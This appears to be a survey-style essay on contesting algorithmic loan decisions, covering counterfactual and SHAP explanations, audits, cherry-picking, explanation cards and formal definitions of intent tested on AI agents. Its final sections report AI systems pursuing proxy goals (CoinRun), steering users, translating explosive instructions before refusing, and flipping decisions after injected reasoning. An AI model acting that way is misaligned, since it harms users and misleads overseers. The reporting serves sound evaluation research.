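### Three kinds of evidence that can reverse a decision

The simplest evidence against a decision is that it depended on wrong data. If a lender has recorded someone else's court judgment in an applicant's file, and the model approves her once the record is corrected, the original decision can't be upheld. This assumes that the model is right about the corrected data, but a lender that denied this would cast doubt on its own model. To make such challenges possible, Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to be able to see the data the lender used and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

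Another kind is disagreement among models, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Training a model involves many choices, some of them arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the process. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about one person. Suppose 60 out of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 40 approve her. Either 40 or 60 of them are wrong, depending on whether she should be refused or approved, so a lender that picks one at random has at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance of an epistemically incorrect decision is at least the smaller of the two shares.

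This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 40% describes the lender's procedure before it picks a model. Once the chosen model has refused the applicant, the chance that the refusal is wrong depends on how likely it is that approval was correct, which can't be worked out from the bound. A 60–40 split shows that the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice. That is a good reason to reconsider the refusal, particularly if the lender can't say why its model is better than the others, but it doesn't prove an error.

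The third kind is relevant evidence that the model never received. If software flags a student for cheating, she can produce handwritten notes or a version history that shows how she wrote the text. The accusation may have been reasonable given her answers alone but unreasonable given this evidence as well. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for the best possible predictions, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. In practice, the decision-maker rarely has a model that can process the new evidence, so the student has to persuade a person that it matters enough to change the decision.

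### What counterfactuals reveal, and asking for more of them

All of this concerns whether a decision was accurate. Counterfactuals can be strongest in challenges on ethical grounds, such as discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. The second applicant can prove the breach with a counterfactual that changes only her district, without showing that she would have repaid the loan.

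Real cases are often less direct. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. His case depends on showing that a better test score would have got him an interview. But he would also have to show that his illness caused the low score and that it had little or no bearing on how well he could do the job, and a counterfactual can't establish either.

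Counterfactuals are less reliable at exposing faulty data. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can see that hers already is, but a counterfactual about some other feature wouldn't reveal the error. It would be easier for the bank to show her its records and ask whether they are correct. Wachter and colleagues had hoped that counterfactuals would help here, since someone might otherwise have to check tens of thousands of items without knowing which ones mattered. Showing the records is clearly better for a short mortgage file, but for a very large file, pointing to the data that mattered could save a lot of work.

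The model may also apply a generally sound pattern to the wrong person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which pattern to dispute, but he needs to know his diagnosis and enough medicine to see why the pattern may not apply to him.

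Because no automatic procedure can predict which counterfactual a person needs, Huang and Grote propose that people choose their own and query the model several times. Behm could test whether changing his personality score, then his race, then both would have got him the job, instead of learning only that a doctorate would have, which is true but useless. This would also make it harder for an organisation to pick the explanations that suit it. Since people may not know what to ask, Huang and Grote want case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge to help them.

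This would cost money, and the number of queries would have to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. For the lender with three yes-or-no features, eight queries reveal the entire rule. Barocas and colleagues had already warned that companies worried about their intellectual property, or about applicants gaming the system, were unlikely to allow much exploration.

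Two questions to the model are enough to find the breach if both are about someone with a sufficient income and a short credit history, once inside district A and once outside it. The second applicant already knows that the lender refused her, so she needs only one question, in which she changes her address. If the first applicant changes only her address, the model refuses her again, and she may well conclude that the district doesn't matter. To find the breach, she would have to ask about someone whose income and credit history both differ from her own.

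## What the recipient of an explanation can infer and check

Most refused applicants cannot query a lender's model. They receive one decision and at best one explanation, and have to work out from these how the lender treats other people. A dishonest lender can make this harder, but even an honest one may give them very little information.

### How much an honest explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues judge an explanation by the models it excludes. The recipient begins with a class *F* of models that the lender might be using. Once she knows the decision, she can discard every model that would have decided her case differently, leaving *F*(predict). The explanation then lets her discard every model for which it would be wrong, leaving *F*(explain). An explanation that excludes nothing further is trivial. For example, "The system refused you because its output was a refusal" is perfectly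 faithful but trivial. A plausible story that someone made up without looking at the model is also trivial.

Excluding a few odd models is not much better. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if *F*(explain) is also less complex than *F*(predict), and they measure complexity by how well a class can fit random noise. Draw *n* people at random, flip a coin to give each a label σ of +1 or −1, and find the model *f* in the class whose outputs match these labels best. The average of this best match over many draws is the Rademacher complexity:

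*R*(*F*) = E [ max over *f* in *F* of (1/*n*) Σ σ(*i*) *f*(*x*(*i*)) ]

If a class of models can fit any pattern of coin flips, the recipient learns nothing from knowing that the lender's model belongs to that class.

The lender from the earlier sections approves people who have sufficient income and either a long credit history or an address outside district A. Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of application, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If an approval counts as +1 and a refusal as −1, *n* is 1, and the eight kinds are equally common, the complexity is the share of the eight kinds whose outcome the recipient can't yet predict. The table shows this share for the first applicant, who has insufficient income, a long history and an address in district A.

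| What she knows | Rules that fit | Of these, rules that comply with the policy | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the refusal | 128 | 8 | 0.875 |
| Also that a sufficient income would have reversed it | 64 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Also that no other single change would have | 16 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The refusal and its SHAP values | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One of the two compliant rules in the third row, "approve if income is sufficient", never uses the district but has the same counterfactual for this applicant as the lender's rule. Their SHAP values differ, because the compliant rule gives −0.5 to income and 0 to the other features, while the lender's rule gives −0.042 to the district. None of the other 255 rules both refuses her and produces the lender's SHAP values. If she knows that the lender compared her with all eight kinds of application equally, she can reconstruct the rule from her refusal and its SHAP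 values and prove the breach, even though the district made no difference to her outcome.

The counterfactual in the second row is also informative, because the complexity falls from 0.875 to 0.75. But one in sixteen of the remaining rules complies with the policy, the same proportion as before, so if she considers all the rules equally likely, she has learned nothing about compliance. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition establishes whether an explanation carries information, but not what the information is about.

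### Why complex models are different

Real models rarely have only 256 possible forms. Income can take thousands of values, and a model may treat each differently. Günther and colleagues proved that common explanations are often uninformative for such models, even if the software computes them perfectly. Their results cover gradients (how steeply the output changes with each feature), SHAP values, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is a condition such as "income below €20,000 and less than two years in the job", together with the share of people meeting it who get the same decision as the applicant. Many of the results concern decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions needed to sort any one person.

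| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | That the slope is limited and can't change too quickly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A limit on the depth, or a limit on the slope together with the model's score for the altered data |

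A gradient describes how a model's score changes at a single point. An applicant may learn that her score rises with income at exactly her present income, but it could still fall if she earned one euro more. Limiting the steepness of the slope does not rule this out, because a gentle rise can immediately turn into a gentle fall. The slope must also change slowly. Even if the model is almost a straight line, tiny, steep wiggles can prevent the gradient from showing the overall trend, since it describes only the wiggle at the applicant's income.

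The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP averages the model's output over the whole population. But an applicant's SHAP values depend only on that average and on the outputs for data that share at least one exact value with hers. If the features are continuous, hardly anyone else has exactly her income, so a deep enough tree can give everyone else almost any output without changing her SHAP values. This also holds when the model is a sum of separate trees, one for each feature. SHAP then recovers exactly how much the model adds for her income, but the amount may be completely different for someone who earns a euro more. The lender's scorecard did not have this problem because an address is either in district A or outside it.

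A provider can make an explanation informative again by disclosing a limit on the model or by making the explanation cover more people. An anchor without exceptions is informative even for trees of any depth, because it fixes the outcome for everyone who meets its condition. A counterfactual becomes informative for all the models in the table if the provider guarantees that no smaller change would have changed the outcome. Günther and colleagues point out that, in practice, the software stops at some nearby point with a different outcome, with no guarantee that it is the nearest.

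None of this measures how much the recipient learns. The theorem about SHAP applies whether trees are limited to a depth of 3 or 50, but a tree of depth 50 can divide people into more than a quadrillion groups. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount learned to future work.

They also conclude that, unless the provider vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability, "one cannot deduce any tangible information from these explanations". This goes too far, because the second applicant, who has a sufficient income and a short credit history, can use one counterfactual that changes only her address to prove that the lender breached its policy. For a complex model, such a counterfactual is uninformative by their definition, because it reveals the outcome of only one more application. The theorems are a much bigger problem for a lender that wants to use explanations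 to prove it complied, since it would have to rule out breaches across all possible applications.

### Checking that an explanation is true

All of this assumes that the explanation is correct. Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual by submitting the altered application. Applicants without access could pool the decisions and explanations they received, perhaps through a consumer organisation, and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many cases this would take.

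A local explanation can be treated as a simple rule for a region around the applicant, such as "the lender refuses people aged 30 to 35 who earn less than €20,000". In an audit based on this definition, the auditor receives the data, decisions and explanations of randomly chosen people and can't ask for anything else. She sets a threshold γ, say 10%, and counts an explanation as bad if its rule gives the wrong result for at least that share of the people in its region. She then tries to estimate what share of all explanations are bad.

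To test an explanation, she needs other people from its region. If the smallest region contains a fraction λ of the population, she has to look at about 1/λ people to find even one of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that no clever method of combining the cases gets around this in general. For every auditing method, there are models and explanations for which the number of cases needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also describe a method that needs roughly

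1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring constants and logarithms, where ε₁ is the tolerated error in the threshold and ε₂ the tolerated error in the estimate. The size of the regions is therefore the main obstacle.

Regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, and the model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. If a linear rule is used to explain the model in a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−*d*) of all the data. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

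Real customer data do not lie on nested spheres, and the general theorem describes the worst case. The theorem also requires at least one continuous feature, so it does not apply to the lender with three yes-or-no features. An auditor of that lender would need to look at about 22 random applications on average to see all eight kinds, and would then know the whole rule. The analysis does not cover SHAP values because they do not come with a region or a rule. For tables with few features, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors can cover enough people to make an audit possible.

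They add that passing such an audit is necessary for trusting a provider but not sufficient. The first applicant's explanation illustrates this. The rule "The lender refuses everyone with an insufficient income" applies to half the population and has no exceptions. An auditor could confirm it from a few dozen cases without learning that the lender uses the district against people with sufficient incomes.

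### When the provider has something to hide

A lender that has breached its own policy has good reason not to help applicants find out. Bordt and colleagues call such a situation adversarial. In a cooperative situation, such as engineers debugging their own model, everyone wants the explanation that reveals the most. Their argument that post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial situations has five steps:

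1. An explanation helps someone to contest a decision, or to do better next time, only if it is true.
2. For a complex model, there is no single true reason for a decision against which anyone could check the explanation.
3. The provider chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data, and different choices lead to different explanations.
4. The provider can therefore pick an explanation that suits it, and nobody can show that another would have been more correct.
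5. An examiner with enough access to check the explanations could test the decisions directly, and would no longer need the explanations.

Bordt and colleagues support the third step with experiments on public datasets. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from one model for a typical applicant also worked on a second model that had reached the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but even where they agreed, their SHAP values for the same patient could differ. On breast cancer data, the researchers trained one classifier on the real diagnoses, with 96% accuracy, and another on random labels. It was hard to tell from the SHAP values which classifier had been trained on the real diagnoses.

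The lender can also choose which applications to compare an applicant with. The first applicant could reconstruct the rule because the lender had compared her with all eight kinds of application. If the lender had compared her only with one approved neighbour who has a sufficient income and a long history, income would get −1 and the other features 0. The compliant rule "approve if income is sufficient" gives the same values, so she could not use them to prove that the lender's rule was non-compliant.

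The parties' interests are only partly opposed. A lender loses money when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it may be glad if an applicant spots an error in her file. It has much less reason to reveal that it discriminates. Bordt and colleagues also observe that people come to trust an expert whose explanations hold up over the years, whereas a provider in a single exchange has no such reason to be truthful. The single exchange fits an applicant who asks for one loan better than a regulator who supervises the same bank for decades.

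The second step is right about shares of credit, since no method of dividing credit is the only correct one. But even for the most complex model, some questions have exactly one correct answer, such as whether the lender would have approved the second applicant at an address outside district A. Most of the lender's freedom comes from choosing which question to answer. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants choose their own questions, which would remove much of this freedom, although the lender could still lie or train a different model.

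The fifth step is persuasive for an examiner who has the time and skill to use her access. Bordt and colleagues do not object to her using tests that resemble explanation algorithms, as long as she designs and runs them herself. SHAP values could show her which of 200 features to examine first. They reject relying on explanations from the party under examination. They also admit that more research is needed on what an examiner can establish through queries alone.

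An applicant with no access to the lender's system may have only the lender's explanation to go on. She should give it more weight when it hurts the lender. A lender has little reason to invent a counterfactual showing that it used her address against her, but strong reason to prefer one that doesn't mention the address. An explanation from an interested party can therefore be good evidence of a breach but very poor evidence of compliance.

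### Cherry-picking

A lender can exploit this without lying by choosing the most convenient of several true explanations, which critics often call cherry-picking. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines the term precisely. In its example, Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, so he should have given her the second explanation, which changes one feature instead of two.

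Their definition requires the provider to fix in advance which models it considers, which methods it uses to generate counterfactuals, and how it ranks the results, including how it breaks ties. Together, the models and methods produce a set of candidates for each person. The provider cherry-picks if it reports any candidate except the one it ranks first.

Bob is guilty under this definition, but a lender would not be if its fixed ranking always put a longer credit history ahead of a different address, even though such a ranking keeps the district out of every counterfactual. Hinns and colleagues deliberately do not address whether a ranking is fair, though they say that frequent ties cast doubt on it.

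A provider can also choose how to rank counterfactuals after seeing them. For example, a woman of 30 with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job might have two counterfactuals. One raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender. The other raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. The first changes fewer features, but the second is slightly closer, at 1.025 against 1.044, if the provider measures distance after putting all features on a common scale. Both measures are standard, so a provider that wants to leave out gender can choose the one under which the second counterfactual ranks first. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance.

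They tested how easily an auditor would notice that an imaginary provider was avoiding any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The test used a census dataset, a random forest model and DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals. With all the code, the auditor could rerun the process and compare the results with the provider's claims. When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, she could see that it often hadn't. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the first ten cases looked consistent with that claim, but after checking 100 she found eight in which a candidate with fewer changes existed.

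Detection became much harder without the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with many seeds, with and without the ban on sensitive features, and averaged the number of changed features over 500 people. Avoiding sensitive features should require more changes, since the program has fewer options. Yet in 25 of 100 paired runs, the restricted version needed fewer. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so chance can affect the number of changes more than the restriction does. An auditor who sees only averages therefore can't tell whether a result reflects a biased choice or an unlucky seed.

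Detection is impossible if the auditor has only the explanations and the provider may have used any model, method and ranking, because every explanation would rank first under some combination of these. Knowing that the model belongs to a simple class can help, because a simple model may be unable to produce a particular set of explanations.

These experiments involve one dataset and mostly one rather haphazard search method, so a more thorough search might make cherry-picking harder to excuse. Even so, a recipient can prove cherry-picking by finding one better candidate explanation, but can rule it out only by checking every candidate, including any that the provider tried and never disclosed. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard procedures and reproducible explanations over trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards. They also cite research showing that people can make a discriminatory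 model's explanations look harmless.

If an auditor can query the model, it is simpler for her to change the recorded sex of each person in the sample and count how many decisions change, much as Bordt and colleagues suggest. She would not need to know why Bob chose a particular explanation.

### Explanation cards

Several of the researchers who proved that explanations of complex models are uninformative have since proposed a remedy. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls for providers to attach a short text to each explanation, stating which conclusions the recipient may draw from it. The provider has to run additional tests on the model to determine those conclusions, but software can then produce the text from a template.

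Their first example is a card for a loan applicant, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data. The lender has refused an applicant who has no savings, and the card advises her to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that:

- the advice remains valid if she saves more than that, as long as she does not open a checking account
- her housing and other loans make no difference
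- changes in her job or the number of her dependants might lead to another refusal
- the lender refuses similar applicants for the same reason and gives them the same advice, if they are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have saved less than 100 marks.

The warning about the checking account is useful because someone who goes to a bank to open one account might well open both. An ordinary counterfactual would not have included it. Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual is informative in their earlier sense if it comes with information about a region, either one around the altered data in which approval is certain or one around the applicant in which the same change works for everyone. If the region is tiny, the applicant can see that on the card and knows not to rely on the advice.

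The second card is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, SHAP gives age a value of −0.22. Most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, while a 53-year-old has a value of about 0. The doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older, but this can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients, but the predicted risk falls when a program raises one patient's age and leaves everything else unchanged. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a plot for age does not show these changes.

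To expose such cases, the card takes the 50 patients most similar to this one, plots their SHAP values for age, and fits a curve to the values. The program then varies each patient's age, records the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction, and draws these as dotted lines around the curve. The doctor can read the curve as the approximate effect of age on the prediction for patients like this one if the dotted lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

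A theorem also supports this. If, among similar patients, the variance remaining in each feature's SHAP value once that feature is known is at most ε on average, then a sum of separate functions, one for each of the *d* features, approximates the model with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε. For ten features, this bound is 100ε, so ε must be very small for the guarantee to be useful.

Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards help people, and leave user studies to future work. They concede that every explanation method and use needs its own card, and that the SHAP card is rather technical. A busy doctor may not have time to study two dotted lines for every feature.

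The cards also depend on the provider's honesty, because the provider runs the tests and writes the text, but they make a false claim easier to refute. If a 25-year-old with no checking account and 50 marks in savings gets a loan, the last statement on the loan card is wrong, and applicants who compare their results could discover this. But the provider still chooses which counterfactual to put on the card. The lender could truthfully tell the second applicant that a longer credit history would have got her the loan as long as her income remained sufficient, and that her address would then make no difference. She could easily take this as confirmation that the lender ignores where people live.

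## Whether the system itself had an intention

Even an explanation that applicants could fully check would describe how a system treats people, not whether it intended to treat them that way. The law sometimes depends on that intention. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of spoofing, which means placing orders on an exchange with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. An honest trader may also cancel orders when prices move. Deciding whether software was spoofing therefore requires a definition of what it means for software to intend to cancel an order.

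### What an intention is

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason. In her best-known example, a man has a reason for each thing he does: he moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside with water he knows is contaminated. But if someone asks why he is making the pump click and he replies that he hadn't noticed, the clicking was not intentional.

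Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treated intentions as parts of plans. People can have conflicting desires, but their intentions have to be consistent. In an example Ashton uses, someone in London who intends to fly to Los Angeles tomorrow can't also intend to fly to Shenzhen then. Once she has settled on Los Angeles, she stops deliberating, works out how to get there and rules out options that would conflict with the trip.

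Daniel Dennett held that ascribing aims to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour, and that no further fact about its inner life is needed. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, does better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its code. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal measure built on this idea, which scores how well a supposed set of preferences predicts what a system does.

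Each of these views sets a different condition for software to have an intention. Under Anscombe's, the software must answer her question, though whether a language model's answers about itself are true is a separate problem. Under Bratman's, it must form plans and keep to them, while Dennett's requires only that its behaviour be predictable.

### Would the agent have chosen differently?

Computer scientists have turned the idea of acting for a reason into a test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with Alice, who waters her plants so that they grow. She would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so under this test she intends their growth.

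A numerical example shows how the test works. Suppose a lender lets a software agent decide whether to withdraw all its loan offers from district A. Withdrawing reduces losses from unpaid loans, leaves the residents without credit, and costs 20 units in lost business. There are two versions of the agent, which differ in their utilities, the numbers that represent how much an agent prefers each outcome:

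- Agent 1 gives 100 units to lower losses and 0 to the residents losing credit.
- Agent 2 gives 30 units to lower losses and 70 to the residents losing credit.

Withdrawing is worth 80 to both agents and staying is worth 0, so both withdraw, and the consequences are the same. The next table shows what each would do if some of those consequences were certain to happen anyway. The first number is the value of withdrawing and the second the value of staying.

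| Certain to happen anyway | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 80 or 0: withdraws | 80 or 0: withdraws |
| Losses fall | 80 or 100: stays | 80 or 30: withdraws |
| Residents lose credit | 80 or 0: withdraws | 80 or 70: withdraws |
| Both outcomes | 80 or 100: stays | 80 or 100: stays |

Agent 1 stays once lower losses are assured, so it withdrew to reduce losses, and the residents' loss of credit was a side effect. Agent 2 stays only if both lower losses and the residents' loss of credit are assured, so it withdrew to bring about both. Making an outcome impossible instead of certain would lead to the same choices here, because either way withdrawing no longer affects that outcome.

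Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, state the test formally. They represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities over possible situations and its preferences as a utility function *u*. The agent intends to affect the outcomes *O* by action *a* if *O* is part of a set *O*′ for which

E[*u*(*a*)] ≤ max over *a*′ of E[*u*(*a*′, with *O*′ as it would be under *a*)]

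and no smaller part of *O*′ satisfies the inequality. The left side is the expected utility of what the agent did. The right side is that of the best alternative *a*′, if the alternative came with the outcomes in *O*′ for free. For Agent 1, *O*′ contains only lower losses. For Agent 2, it contains both outcomes.

This identifies what the agent was trying to influence, but not in which direction. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer knows that the operation may be fatal. To avoid concluding that she intended the patient's death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an intended outcome must be possible and must be the best one the agent thought possible. The agent must also have had a choice, so a person who has an epileptic seizure does not intend it.

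As with SHAP values, someone has to choose the comparison. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist chooses between a programme that supports five schools and four clinics and another that supports two schools and five clinics. He values each school or clinic at 1 and the overhead at −1, so he picks the first programme, by 8 to 6. If the alternative is the second programme, guaranteeing the five schools would raise its value to 9 and he would switch, so by the definition he intends to support only the schools. If the alternative is to do nothing, guaranteeing only the schools or only the clinics would make it worth 5 or 4, which is not enough to make him switch. Guaranteeing both would make it worth 9, so he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second result and suggest that doing nothing is often the natural comparison. In a dispute, though, each side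 could probably defend the comparison that suited it.

Ward and colleagues found a different fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose a video app's recommendation system earns a reward whenever the user watches, and its best possible result is that the user falls asleep with the app running. The system can't influence whether the user falls asleep. Because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only the best possible outcome as intended, their definition implies that the system intends the user to watch only when she falls asleep, which is backwards. Ward and colleagues instead suppose that an outcome is guaranteed only in certain circumstances, and look for the smallest set of circumstances in which that guarantee would make an alternative decision just as good. The system then intends an awake user to watch, but not a sleeping one. They prove that, under their definition, an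 agent can intentionally cause only what its decision causes according to its own model of the world.

Both definitions require knowledge of the agent's beliefs and utilities, which an outsider rarely has. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, in which a system intends an outcome if it changes what it does when an observer guarantees that outcome. This version also uses the smallest possible sets. An observer could tell Agent 1 from Agent 2 without knowing their utilities, by guaranteeing lower losses and watching which one stays. The two versions agree if the system makes the best choice in every altered situation and changes its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

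### Effects that the agent foresaw

Agent 1 did not aim to deprive the residents of credit, but it may have known that it would. Criminal lawyers call this oblique intent. In an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but knows that they will almost certainly die if it explodes. English judges direct juries in such cases that they may infer intent only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this.

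*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to the bomber. The insurance money is worth 100 to him, going shopping is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would go shopping. If the deaths were certain anyway but the money was not, he would still plant the bomb. By that definition, he did not intend to kill anyone.

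Ashton's definition of oblique intent therefore leaves utilities out. An agent that intends a result *y* by action *a* also obliquely intends a side effect *x* if at least one of these probabilities, as the agent estimates them, exceeds a threshold *C*:

P(*x* | *a*) > *C*  or  P(*x* | *a*, *y*) > *C*

The second probability covers the case of a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if the bomber's plan succeeds. A court doesn't have to know how the agent valued the deaths under either probability, and under the first it doesn't have to identify the agent's aim.

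For direct intent, Ashton requires that the agent could have acted otherwise, could observe the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. An implicit aim is enough, and the agent has one if it had another option that it thought less likely to cause the result. Ashton argues that courts already reason this way when someone fires a gun at a person's head. Read literally, however, the clause makes every foreseen and avoidable side effect a direct aim, including the deaths on the aircraft. It works better as a rule of evidence than as part of a definition.

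The definitions disagree about Agent 1, assuming it knew what withdrawal would do to the residents.

| Definition | What an examiner needs to know | Did Agent 1 intend the residents to lose credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test, subjective version | The agent's beliefs and utilities | No |
| Counterfactual test, behavioural version | What the agent does in altered situations | No |
| Direct intent with implicit aim | The agent's options and forecasts | Yes |
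| Oblique intent | The agent's forecasts, and that it intended something | Yes |

### A loan classifier has no plan to vary

The lender from the earlier sections decides by a fixed rule about income, credit history and district. Ashton thinks an agent needs certain capacities before it can intend anything, including plans, preferences about the future and a model of what its actions cause, and the rule has none of these.

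Suppose every other bank has already left district A, so its residents will have no credit whatever this lender does. The second applicant lives there and her details have not changed, so the rule still refuses her. It would also refuse her if the lender's profits were guaranteed. The rule receives three facts about an applicant and nothing about what happens after a decision, so it cannot refuse anyone in order to bring about a consequence. The same is true of a classifier with 200 features if it only maps an application to a score.

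The district's SHAP value of −0.292 for this refusal therefore can't show that the system aimed to exclude anyone, and neither could a better method, because the system had no aim.

The learning algorithm that produces such a classifier might be said to have a goal, such as reducing errors in predicting repayment. If residents of district A had repaid more often, it might have produced a different rule. But people choose that goal, so what it was meant to achieve is a question about their intent. They write it into the training code, where an examiner can read it without an explanation of any individual decision.

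### Changing an agent's situation

AI agents that combine a language model with memory, tools and a goal can choose a series of steps and revise them. An examiner can change an agent's situation and see how it responds.

Ward and colleagues first applied their test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the trained agent reliably ran there. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although nobody could have known this from its successful games. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was.

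Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, subject to allergies. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

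In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 just agreed that this would make a good breakfast, but if the user had mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. The apple version served as a control, showing that GPT-4 was not just reacting to the name of any fruit. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first, so the test also detected an intended means to the goal.

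A third test shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and claimed to know already how to make it. Applied mechanically, the method implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the name led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. The added sentence established that the user would know how to make the explosive either way, but it also drew attention to the danger, and it is hard to write a prompt that does one without the other.

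Language models can also change their decisions for much worse reasons. In an experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid and inserted a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. Although nothing on the grid had changed, the model switched to that move in every case where it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 95%. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of intention unless the answer stays the same when the inserted sentence is replaced with similar ones that leave the outcome open.

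Arghal and colleagues altered the agent's environment. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through small mazes towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. This is good evidence that the agent usually fetched the key to get through the door. But the useless key still influenced the agent somewhat, since 75% of its wrong moves in those runs were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one containing a useless key, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. Perhaps it had learned from its training data that keys tend to matter.

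Agents can also fail such tests because they lack the ability to pass them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. They measured how well a model did each part of a task on its own, calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it made full use of those abilities, and defined goal-directedness as

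(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's measuring ability would give 18 cm. If it achieves 17 cm, it has gained 2 of the possible 3 cm, so its score is 2/3. Most of the eight models tested scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger job. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The distinction between lacking an ability and not using it still matters for judging intent, because an agent that fails to prevent harm may have been careless or incapable instead of indifferent.

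One altered situation is often too little evidence to determine whether a system had an intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a procedure that computes an "intention quotient" from an agent's behaviour, along with a measure of how much agency it had. If the agency is too low or the quotient falls between two thresholds, the procedure generates similar scenarios and adds them to the evidence until it can reach a conclusion or hits a limit.

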